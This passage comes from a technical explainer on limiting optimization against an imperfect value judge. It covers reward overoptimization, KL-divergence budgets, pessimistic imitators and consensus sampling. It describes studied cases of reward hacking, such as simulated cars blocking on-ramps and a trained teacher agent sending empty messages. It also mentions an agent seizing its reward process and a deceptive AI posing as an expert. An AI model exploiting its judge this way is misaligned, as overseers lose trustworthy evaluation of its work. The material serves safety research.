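# Keeping optimized plans within the region where a value judge was validated

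## Why a judge is trusted only near the plans it was tested on

A value judge is a model that gives a numerical rating of how good a plan or its outcome is. People build one when the judgments they want are impractical to collect. For example, nobody can ask several thousand people to think for a month about each of a million candidate plans, but a language model can predict in a second what those people would conclude. The number it returns is the judge score. This score is meant to estimate the plan's true value, which here is how far people would approve of the plan on reflection.

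The best-known example of a similar judge is the reward model used to train chatbots. In the usual procedure, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, annotators compare pairs of answers, and engineers fit a reward model to their choices, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They also warn that the language model may drift far from where it started and exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of getting better. The same problem can arise with any judge and any optimizer, meaning any process that searches for high scores, whether it retrains a model or only sorts a list.

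### What validation measures

Builders validate a judge before relying on it. They sample plans, get trusted verdicts on them by a slow and expensive method, such as having a panel deliberate or waiting to see how the plans turn out, and compare those verdicts with the judge's scores. They draw the sample from the base distribution, which is a probability distribution over familiar plans. A reference policy is a rule or model whose outputs follow that distribution, such as an ordinary language model asked for plans. The validated region consists of the plans that occur often enough in the base distribution for the builders to have measured the judge's accuracy on them.

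Validation produces an average in which common plans count for a lot and rare ones for almost nothing. Language models can do very well on such averages, even in ethics. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at .95 with people's ratings. But a correlation ignores any uniform stretching or squeezing of the scale, so it can be high even when the ratings themselves differ. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) cites a preregistered study in which model and human averages correlated almost perfectly, although the model's ratings differed from the human mean on most scenarios and covered a much narrower range.

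Tests on new material are also rare. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared a language model's answers with people's on new scenarios.

Average agreement can mislead even when every plan is familiar, because choosing well depends on comparing the options for a single task. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts and compared the scores with stored reference labels. The correlation over all the answers was 0.47, which many teams would accept, but picking the top-scored answer for each prompt captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect picking would have brought over a random choice. Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and the judge's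 scores reflected this fairly well. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27, and the judge gave about two thirds of pairs identical scores.

Part of this problem is easy to fix. When Landesberg had the judge compare two answers side by side, the share of the possible gain it captured on those pairs rose from 21% to 61%. Picking by score still beat picking at random, so the judge's errors in this experiment only reduced the gain. The harm can be greater when the search is wider and some of the errors are large.

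### Three kinds of plan

A small numerical example shows how. Suppose the base distribution produces three types of plan.

| Type | Base probability | Judge score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary plans | 0.9899 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, excellent plans | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C, plans that mislead the judge | 0.0001 | 1.0 | −10 |

Plans drawn from the base distribution have an average true value of about 0.502 and an average judge score of about 0.503, so the judge's scores are about 0.001 too high on average. Validation would probably show no error at all, because a sample of 1,000 plans has about a 90% chance of containing no type C plan, in which case every score matches its verdict exactly. The builders would need about 30,000 trusted verdicts to have a 95% chance of including at least one type C plan.

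An optimizer that searches without limit for the highest-scoring plan picks type C every time, and the true value is −10. The judge has not changed since validation, but validation measured the size of its errors on plans as they were sampled, whereas the optimizer selected the plan that the judge overrated most. The optimizer should have found B, which is worth 0.8 and lies inside the validated region, since about ten of every 1,000 sampled plans are of that type.

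Type C was deliberately built as a trap, but the tendency it illustrates also occurs without one. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that even when every estimate is unbiased, the option that looks best will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because it looks best partly due to an upward error. This favors options with noisy estimates. The essay *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with five actions worth 10 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 2, and five actions worth −20 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 100. The highest of the ten estimates belongs to one of the bad actions roughly nine times in ten. Adding more options makes the problem worse, since each one is another chance for a large upward error.

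So some of a judge's errors matter much more than others. If the judge scored type A at 0.3 instead of 0.5, its validation record would be terrible, but the optimizer would make the same choice. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this in a stylized model of chatbot training, where true quality is spread evenly and the judge's mistakes only change the order of the answers. When the judge ranked the best answers backwards, results looked acceptable under light optimization and then collapsed as optimization continued. When it ranked only the top tenth correctly and misranked everything else, results came close to the best achievable under moderate optimization. But the model in training seldom produces top answers, so an ordinary validation sample has few of them to test the judge on.

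The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes overoptimization, in which the judge's score keeps rising while true value falls, as a classic hazard. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Under normal driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so average speed is a sensible thing to score. A policy trained to maximize it parked the self-driving cars on the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then flowed freely, but the cars stuck behind them on the ramps never arrived. Human drivers almost never stop on an on-ramp indefinitely, so no sample of ordinary driving would have exposed the flaw.

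Hard optimization of an imperfect score doesn't always do harm. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, considers a world with two goods, such as happiness and beauty, limited resources to divide between them, and a score that counts only happiness. Maximizing the score drives beauty to its minimum and leaves a total value of about 4.25, which is a loss for someone who began with 3 of each good but a small gain for someone who began with 2 of each. The second person gains because beauty can't fall below zero in this world. *Goodhart's Curse* makes a similar point about well-behaved statistical errors. If score and true value follow a joint bell curve with a positive correlation, choosing the highest score is still the best strategy, though the result will disappoint.

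The result in the three-plan example also depends on how bad the misjudged plans are. If type C were worth 0.6, the unlimited optimizer would get less than the predicted 1.0 but still do better than the base distribution, whose average true value would then be about 0.503. A validation sample with no misjudged plans gives no information about how bad they can be. Limiting the search therefore protects against harmful errors, but it gives up some value when the errors would have been harmless.

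### Measuring how far a search has gone

This kind of protection requires a measure of how far the optimized policy departs from the base distribution. The basic quantity is the density ratio p(x)/b(x), where p(x) is the probability of plan x under the optimized policy and b(x) is its probability under the base distribution. The ratio is how many times more likely the plan is under the optimized policy.

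density ratio of x = p(x) / b(x)

Capping the ratio limits how much rare errors can matter. If no plan becomes more than ten times more likely than it was, type C can appear at most once in a thousand plans, however highly the judge scores it.

The density ratio is defined for a single plan. Describing a whole policy requires an average, and two are in common use. One is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio under the optimized policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

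KL = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / b(x) )

Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, again under the optimized policy, and subtracts one so that two identical distributions come out at zero.

χ² = Σ p(x) · ( p(x) / b(x) ) − 1

In an example with two possible plans, the base distribution produces a dull plan with probability 0.9 and a clever one with probability 0.1, and the optimized policy produces each half the time. The density ratios are 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for the dull plan and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the clever one. The KL divergence is 0.5 × ln 0.56 + 0.5 × ln 5, about 0.51 nats. The chi-squared divergence is 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 5 − 1, about 1.78.

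The two numbers are close here, but the gap between them grows quickly as a policy concentrates on rarer plans. A policy that always picks type B has a density ratio of 100 on those plans, a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 99. For a policy that always picks type C, the figures are 10,000, 9.2 nats and 9,999. Moving from B to C doubles the KL divergence but multiplies the chi-squared divergence by about 100.

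### Likely text, likely actions, likely consequences

All of this assumes we know what makes a plan familiar. The formulas can be applied to any description of a plan, and their results can vary greatly with the description chosen.

A plan may be familiar as text, meaning that its wording resembles text the judge and the reference policy have already processed. This kind of familiarity is the easiest to measure, since a language model assigns a probability to any string of words, but it can be a poor guide to whether the judge will be right. Schröder and colleagues took 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies and changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning shifted. In one, a man cuts off a village elder's beard to shame him, which they changed to "shave him". People's average rating moved from −2.94, clearly wrong, to 0.48, about neutral, while GPT-4o-mini's moved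 only from −3.90 to −3.82. Changing one letter was enough to make the model badly wrong about a scenario it had judged correctly. However, GPT-4o-mini is a small model, people disagreed a good deal about the altered items, and a stronger judge may well detect the difference.

Unfamiliar wording can also change a judge's verdict when the event stays the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 everyday dilemmas from an internet forum and on rewritten versions that kept the moral conflict intact. Trivial edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, not much more than the models' inconsistency from one run to the next. Retelling the story from a neutral first-person or third-person point of view flipped 24.3%. An optimizer that writes its own plan descriptions can choose the wording that scores best.

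A separate question is whether each action is familiar, meaning that the reference policy would often take it in that situation. Even when each action is familiar, small departures from the reference policy can add up over a long plan. If each of 1,000 steps is only 1.01 times likelier than under the reference policy, the whole sequence is about 21,000 times likelier. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a simulator of diabetes care, where the judge score put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The optimized policy tended to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy, and its choices looked nearly normal at any single moment, but over time the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

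A plan departs in its consequences when it leads to states of the world that plans from the base distribution rarely reach. Even a plan with ordinary wording and ordinary steps can lead to a state nobody has evaluated. This is usually the kind of departure people care about, and it is the hardest to check because checking it requires predicting what the plan will do. Laidlaw and colleagues work with a policy's occupancy measure, which is the distribution of states and actions it passes through.

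### Four ways to hold the search back

Engineers and theorists have proposed four kinds of limit. The first subtracts a penalty from the judge's score that grows as the optimized policy moves away from the reference policy. The second draws a plan at random from, say, the top-scoring hundredth of what the base distribution produces, instead of taking the single best plan. The third replaces the judge's best guess with a low estimate wherever the evidence about a plan is thin. The fourth advances the search in steps, going a little way past the validated region and then stopping until trusted verdicts on the new plans come in.

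A penalty, a random draw or a pessimistic estimate doesn't make the judge more accurate about type C, but its mistake less often determines which plan is carried out. Advancing in steps also produces new verdicts, which the builders can use to correct the judge.

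## Choosing the base distribution

All four limits keep the search near the base distribution, so builders must decide what to include in it before they can use any of them. This choice determines which plans they can test the judge on and whose behavior the optimized policy stays close to. A distribution that suits one of these purposes may suit the other badly.

### Where familiar plans come from

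The most direct source is a record of what people have done, such as the plans a city's transport department filed over thirty years. Builders who use it are trusting the planners and the conditions they worked under. They can test the judge well on these plans because they can look up what happened after many of them. But the record doesn't give the probability that a planner would have proposed something nobody filed, and builders can't compute a density ratio without that probability. The record also contains few bad choices, so builders who test a judge only on expert plans learn little about how it scores bad ones. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) points out a similar problem for an agent that learns from expert demonstrations. The agent never observes what follows from the actions experts avoid, and its own small errors lead it into situations the demonstrations don't cover.

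A pretrained language model, trained only to predict text, supplies the missing probabilities and can produce as many plans as the builders are able to check. The forum essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* favors this source because nobody knows how to write out a distribution of safe actions by hand. Its example is a prompt in which a good person describes how they intend to accomplish a task. The builders then have to trust the people who wrote the training data, the model's predictions about them, and the prompt. The essay warns that the model may continue the text as someone who only believes they are good. Prompting for an extremely capable author yields stronger plans but also makes harmful ones more likely, and picking the best of many samples could select the writing of a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. One commenter thought this trade-off mattered less than the possibility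 that the training data were unsafe from the start.

Most chatbot developers use a fine-tuned model, trained further on examples of good answers. According to *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025), this model is usually the reference policy, and optimization starts from it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that staying near it keeps the search where the reward model was trained. Testing also wastes fewer trusted verdicts, because a pretrained model produces many rambling or irrelevant plans, and each one needs a verdict. But the builders have to trust the people who wrote the examples and the effects of the additional training, which may make unusual good plans rarer along with the bad ones. If fine-tuning cut the share of excellent type B plans from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a policy that always picked them would have twice the KL divergence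 from the base.

The most cautious choice is a vetted collection, say 5,000 past plans that a panel has approved. Builders can check the judge on every plan in it, and they need to trust only the panel. But every plan outside the collection has probability zero, so any policy that might produce one has infinite KL divergence from the base distribution. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves, in a related setting, that if the reference policy never produces a successful answer, no policy at a finite KL divergence from it does either, and the best available policy is the reference policy itself. An optimizer with a finite KL limit can therefore only choose among the old plans. The builders could fit a model to the collection to generate similar new plans, but the model would then be the base distribution, and nobody would have vetted its new plans.

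So a base distribution that can produce new plans is nearly always a learned imitation of something the builders trust.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine what goes wrong when engineers limit a search by its distance from an imitator. They distinguish the imitator from the trusted policy, which is how the imitated people act.

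They begin with a proof that needs only two outcomes. Suppose a person faces a choice between a normal action and a forbidden one and never takes the forbidden one. An imitator has learned this almost perfectly and gives the forbidden action a probability of 0.01. The optimized policy is identical to the imitator. With the policy that supplies the average written first, the three divergences are:

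KL(trusted ‖ imitator) = ln(1 / 0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats

KL(optimized ‖ imitator) = 0

KL(optimized ‖ trusted) = 0.99 · ln(0.99 / 1) + 0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0) = ∞

A very accurate imitator can still give probability 0.01 to an action the person never takes. An optimized policy identical to that imitator will sometimes take the action, and lowering the probability doesn't prevent this unless it reaches zero. An optimizer allowed to diverge a little from the imitator can take the action much more often. A policy that takes it every time has a KL divergence of only ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the imitator.

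The problem comes from the direction of the divergence that imitation training reduces. The divergence of the trusted policy from the imitator is large when the imitator gives too little probability to actions people take, but it barely increases when the imitator gives a small probability to actions they never take. An optimizer will favor those actions if they score well.

### Why more data doesn't remove the leftovers

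The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues bears on whether a better imitator, trained on far more data, would leave anything worth exploiting. It concerns an imitator that predicts about as well as possible. This imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. Each additional bit of length halves a program's starting weight, so short programs start with the most weight, and weight then shifts toward the programs that predict the data well. Here the data are a long history of people's actions and observations, and the imitator predicts what they would do next.

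Suppose an event E occurs for the first time. Any program that has predicted people well until then has a twin that copies it until E occurs, then searches for a policy with a nearly maximal score and follows it. The twin is longer only by the code needed to recognize E, compute the score, specify the target score and run the search. If that code is Δ bits long, the twin starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.

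No amount of data about people changes this ratio, because the two programs made identical predictions until E occurred. Every program has such a twin. When E occurs, therefore, at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's total weight lies on programs which predict that people will now maximize the score. For any sequence of actions a,

imitator(a) ≥ 2^−Δ · maximizer(a)

The density ratio is then at most 2^Δ, so its average logarithm, the KL divergence, is at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats. The printed theorem gives a looser bound because it divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying by it. If the additional code were 100 bits long, a KL divergence of 69 nats would be enough for nearly maximal scores over a plan of any length, no matter how carefully the imitated people had always behaved.

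An optimizer can wait for a suitable event by imitating people, which uses none of its budget, and then use the whole budget when the event occurs. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't yet occurred, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Reaching a particular time step can be such an event. Step 2^40 takes very few bits to describe, and however long an agent has been running, easily described steps are still ahead. Testing the judge on past cases can't expose the problem, since none of them contains E.

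The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists close to the base distribution. Whether that policy is harmful depends on the score, and the argument relies on earlier work suggesting that near-maximal scores on an imperfect measure are often bad. The main example is an agent that earns the most reward by taking control of the process that sets its rewards. The theorem also gives no figure for a real system. A limit of 20 nats might still hold, because it corresponds to only about 29 bits of code.

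Cohen and colleagues considered whether another measure of distance would work better than KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A total variation limit of 0.05 lets an optimizer put 5% of its probability on an outcome the reference policy never produces, while a limit on KL divergence at least rules out such outcomes. Cohen and colleagues proved that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are the ones the optimizer scores highest, even if the reference policy is the trusted person and not an imitation.

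### A teacher who stops talking

To look for the same weakness in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play the teacher in a written conversation. They used the pretrained version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with downloadable weights, both as the reference policy and to write the student's replies. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward was the sum of these scores over a transcript of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

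They first tried the usual method, which penalizes the agent at a fixed rate for each token's departure from the reference policy. Once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never began to learn. So they designed a policy with a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it collected much less reward than the others.

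With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher sent empty messages. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and many replies fit into 256 tokens when both sides' messages are empty. The agents used most of the budget on the first few turns. After several blank exchanges, the base model itself gave a high probability to another, so continuing the pattern used almost none of the budget. The agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small for them to change the spacing or reliably get empty replies, but they used nearly all of it to move in that direction.

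GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the 10-nat teacher better than the base model's teacher in 15.3% of comparisons, and the 20-nat teacher better in 11.3%. It rated the 20-nat teacher the more complex or unpredictable of the two in only 4% of comparisons.

A policy that always does what the base model would do once in about 22,000 tries is about 10 nats from the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly doesn't reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is further from the people who wrote the training text than from the model that imitates them.

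The experiment matches only part of the theory. Solomonoff induction can't be computed, and Mixtral, an older model, resembles it loosely at best. The silence also didn't follow an unprecedented event. The proof relies on high-scoring policies being simple, a link the authors say they haven't verified. Silence is simple and probably close to optimal here, but its optimality isn't what makes it simple. The experiment does support the other half of the argument, that a small budget can push a language model into a simple pattern people would hardly ever follow, and that the model's own predictions then sustain it.

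### Budgets for a token and for a whole plan

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on conversations twice as long without raising the total budget. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token halved. Switching patterns uses up divergence only once, and the additional text all comes after the switch. Cohen and colleagues conclude that engineers should consider the total divergence rather than the average per token.

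Engineers commonly spread the KL penalty over tokens, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, so they are likely to watch the per-token figure. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) explains that over complete texts, including the point where each one ends, the expected sum of the token divergences equals the divergence of the whole sequence. An average of 0.01 nats per token therefore comes to 100 nats over a plan of 10,000 tokens.

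The total also indicates how much testing a budget requires. With 10 nats, an optimizer can always choose a kind of plan that appears only once in 22,000 samples from the reference policy, and the builders would need about 66,000 trusted verdicts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such plan. With 20 nats, they would need about 1.5 billion. No panel could check that many, so at 20 nats an optimizer can reach plans on which nobody has tested the judge.

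A strict limit on total divergence can be too restrictive for long plans, which may need many small, harmless changes, some of them only in wording. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* separates the divergence of a text into one part for the action it describes and another for its wording. Since neither part can be negative, a limit on the whole text also limits the change in what the plan does. But when the score depends only on the action, an optimizer does best by leaving the wording alone and using all the allowed divergence to change the action. In a forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a commenter suggested also checking whether a summary of the output looks normal, because a text can be unremarkable token by token and still have a strange summary. The commenter added that a penalty for diverging from the real trusted policy should catch this automatically,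 if engineers could compute it.

### Taking the lowest plausible probability

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) had introduced it for agents that learn by watching a person and can't start over after a mistake. While an ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its hypotheses about the person, this one gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

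In the following example, three hypotheses are equally plausible and the first happens to be true.

| | Ordinary plan | Clever plan | Forbidden plan | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 (true) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | – |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | – |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Lowest | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 |

A policy that always carries out the forbidden plan has a KL divergence of ln 20, or about 3 nats, from the averaging imitator and an infinite KL divergence from the pessimistic one.

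The general guarantee follows from the same comparison. As long as the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the lowest probability they assign can't be higher than the true probability. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger density ratio, so a policy's KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the person. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person, which isn't guaranteed with an ordinary imitator.

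The imitator has to keep the true hypothesis in the plausible set without being told which one it is. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. The chance of ever dropping the true hypothesis is at most α divided by that hypothesis's starting weight. If the starting weight is one in a million, setting α to one in a hundred million keeps the true hypothesis in the set forever with a probability of at least 99%. Choosing α this way requires guessing the starting weight, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they can offer no general guidance on how to do that. They also assume that the true hypothesis is on the list, which they call infeasible in many settings.

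They proved that requests for help become rarer over time and tested the imitator on a toy problem, where it stood in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses about the agent's habits. Over 32,768 steps, of which roughly 12,300 called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Their proof guarantees far less than this. It limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, but with the toy problem's settings and equal starting weights that limit is around 10^50, and the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768 anyway.

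An optimizer held near this imitator must also be allowed not to act. If the plausible hypotheses disagree completely, the imitator gives every action probability zero, so no policy is within any finite budget. The optimizer then stops or asks a person. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this continuing need for oversight may be a serious drawback.

Nobody yet knows how to build the pessimistic imitator for a language model. Training produces one model, but the method needs a ranked list of every plausible model of the person being imitated, including the unlikely ones that give a forbidden action the lowest probability. A few separately trained models might substitute for this list, but if they all give a forbidden plan too high a probability, the lowest of those probabilities will also be too high. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse such an ensemble where a catastrophe is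 possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all relevant hypotheses.

### Attempts to approximate it

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) probably gives the closest practical method so far. It combines several existing models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without needing to know which. It draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give that output, divided by the average of the probabilities from all the models. If it rejects R outputs in a row, it gives no answer. The chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. With s and R both set to 1, this is the lowest-probability rule again, except that it gives no answer where that rule would request help. Applied to the three hypotheses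 in the table, it would return a plan 85% of the time and would never return the forbidden one.

The method's main weakness is that language models seldom produce the same long text. Two harmless models may each write a sensible plan that the other would almost never write word for word, and the overlap between their output distributions can shrink exponentially with length. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap on short, constrained outputs such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. The method could therefore be more useful when the models choose among a few standard plan types than when they write plans freely.

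*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) also relies on agreement. The method trains several policies on separate parts of a human preference dataset and combines them by a worst-case rule that favors what they have in common. This is practical, but it covers only as many hypotheses as there are policies.

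Other researchers keep the requests for help but replace the ranked list of hypotheses with something simpler. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) presents an agent that consults a mentor when its situation is too far from those it has already met. The paper proves that the agent's requests become ever rarer and that its average shortfall relative to the mentor approaches zero. But the guarantee weakens quickly as more features are needed to describe a situation. With n features, the bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). That is T^0.75 for one feature and T^0.995 for a hundred, which is barely better than never learning. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2025) shows that without some assumption about how learnable the mentor is, an agent must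 either keep asking at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies an imitator that may stop where its demonstrations are uninformative.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses the unprecedented events that caused the original problem. Its agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but the agent's built-in assumptions allow for a terrible reward of −L. After a long run of good rewards, it expects more of the same. A simple new event lowers this expectation, because nothing in the agent's experience rules out the event leading to −L. If the expected value falls to −1 or lower, a trusted mentor takes over.

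Ebtekar and Cohen proved that with a large enough L, the agent's own optimizing never brings about a simply describable event before a mentor has done so. Each additional bit in the event's description doubles the L required, and a larger L makes the agent hand over control to a mentor more readily. The agent can't be computed as it stands. The rule also blocks good novelty along with bad, so the agent can't reach a valuable outcome that takes more skill than any mentor has. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more powerful or adventurous mentors, provided someone can first show that those mentors are safe.

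## Penalizing departure from a reference policy with KL divergence

The usual penalty is the KL divergence of the policy in training from the reference policy, multiplied by a positive number β that engineers choose. Training then searches for the policy p that maximizes

expected judge score under p − β · KL(p ‖ b)

where b is the base distribution. β works as an exchange rate between score and divergence. If β is 0.1, moving one nat further from the reference policy pays off only if the expected score rises by more than 0.1. A very large β keeps the policy where it started, and as β approaches zero the search becomes unlimited.

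### The best policy for a given β

The exact solution fits on one line. If s(x) is the judge's score for plan x, the best policy is

p*(x) = b(x) · exp( s(x) / β ) / Z

This policy multiplies each plan's base probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the plan's score. It then divides by Z, the sum of these products over all plans, so that the probabilities add up to one.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking the logarithm of the formula and rearranging gives

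s(x) = β · ln( p*(x) / b(x) ) + β · ln Z

Putting this expression in place of the score in the objective makes the base probabilities cancel, which leaves

objective = β · ln Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second lowers the objective unless p equals p*, so p* is the only policy that maximizes it.

Optimizing the judge's score with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of one plan over another by exp(score difference / β), however rare either plan was under the reference policy. If one plan scores 0.5 higher than another and β is 0.1, its odds relative to the other increase by a factor of about 148. Only plans with a probability of exactly zero under the reference policy remain impossible.

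### The penalty as a way of updating on evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that this formula has the form of Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to one. Here the prior is the reference policy's distribution over plans, and exp(s(x)/β) is the factor contributed by the evidence. Training updates the prior on the information that the plan should be a good one.

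β determines how much the evidence counts. With a weak penalty, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains, the update treats the evidence as certain, while a strong penalty makes the update modest.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why engineers need a penalty. Without one, the best policy produces the single highest-scoring text every time. They call this distribution collapse, and they would object to it even with a perfect judge, because a language model should keep its range and fluency. The argument matters less to someone who wants one excellent plan, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge a case for caring only about the best output in tasks such as translation.

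Under this reading, choosing a target distribution is also a separate problem from training the policy to match it. If the judge overrates some plans, the target is wrong, and better training only brings the policy closer to it. Korbak and colleagues admit that their view offers little guidance on settings such as β.

### The three plans under a penalty

The table applies the formula to the three types of plan in the example from the first section and shows how much depends on β. Type B plans are excellent, and type C plans mislead the judge.

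| β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | KL divergence (nats) | Expected judge score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.9899 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.502 |
| 0.5 | 0.9817 | 0.0181 | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.506 | 0.503 |
| 0.1 | 0.8211 | 0.1666 | 0.0123 | 0.37 | 0.556 | 0.42 |
| 0.05 | 0.1370 | 0.5582 | 0.3048 | 4.4 | 0.820 | −2.53 |

As β falls, the judge score keeps rising, while true value barely improves and then collapses. Even the best β, about 0.4, raises true value by less than 0.001 over the base distribution, although plans worth 0.8 make up 1% of that distribution. The judge scores C above B, so the policy always increases C's share by a larger factor than B's. At a β of 0.1, B becomes 17 times as common and C 123 times as common.

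The size of the false score also matters. At a β of 0.1, if the judge gave type C a score of 2 instead of 1, type C's share would rise from 1.2% to 99.6%.

Rarity gives little protection. For a plan with base probability b to become about as common as ordinary plans, the judge has to score it roughly β · ln(1/b) higher than them. With a β of 0.1, the required advantage is 0.92 for a plan that occurs once in 10,000 samples and 2.07 for one that occurs once in a billion. The second plan is 100,000 times rarer but needs only a little more than twice the advantage.

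### How true value rises and falls with divergence

Gold-standard experiments have tested whether real judges behave this way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, set the pattern for these experiments. Asking people to rate enough outputs would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced them, and its "gold" score counted as true value. This gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers held back a tenth of the comparisons and used the rest to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

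The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted a simple curve. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and c for two fitted constants,

gold score = d · ( a − c · ln d )

The constant a determines the early gains, and c determines how soon they disappear. According to this curve, a policy has lost everything it gained once its KL divergence is 7.4 times the value at which the gold score peaks. Larger reward models had a smaller c, so the policy could diverge further before its gold score fell. The size of the language model had little effect on where the peak occurred, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameter models reaching it at almost the same divergence.

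Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-N, which draws N answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Its gold score rose and then fell at far smaller divergences than with reinforcement learning. The same divergence, such as 10 nats, can therefore reflect very different amounts of optimization, so a limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for another.

Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy reached a higher score from the small reward model at any given divergence, but the gold score at that divergence was no better. The formula for p* explains the higher score, because p* has the highest expected judge score of any policy at its distance from the base distribution. The formula does not ensure that the additional score corresponds to better answers. Gao and colleagues compared the penalty's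 effect to stopping training early, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* likewise reports that in practice explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen divergence.

Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings. Their training algorithm also restrains how far each update moves the policy from a recent version, even in the runs without a KL penalty. And because a model supplied the gold scores, the experiment leaves out the mistakes that people make when they rate answers.

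*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula for the curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's comparisons as the stand-in for true value.

### How much divergence a judge's training data can support

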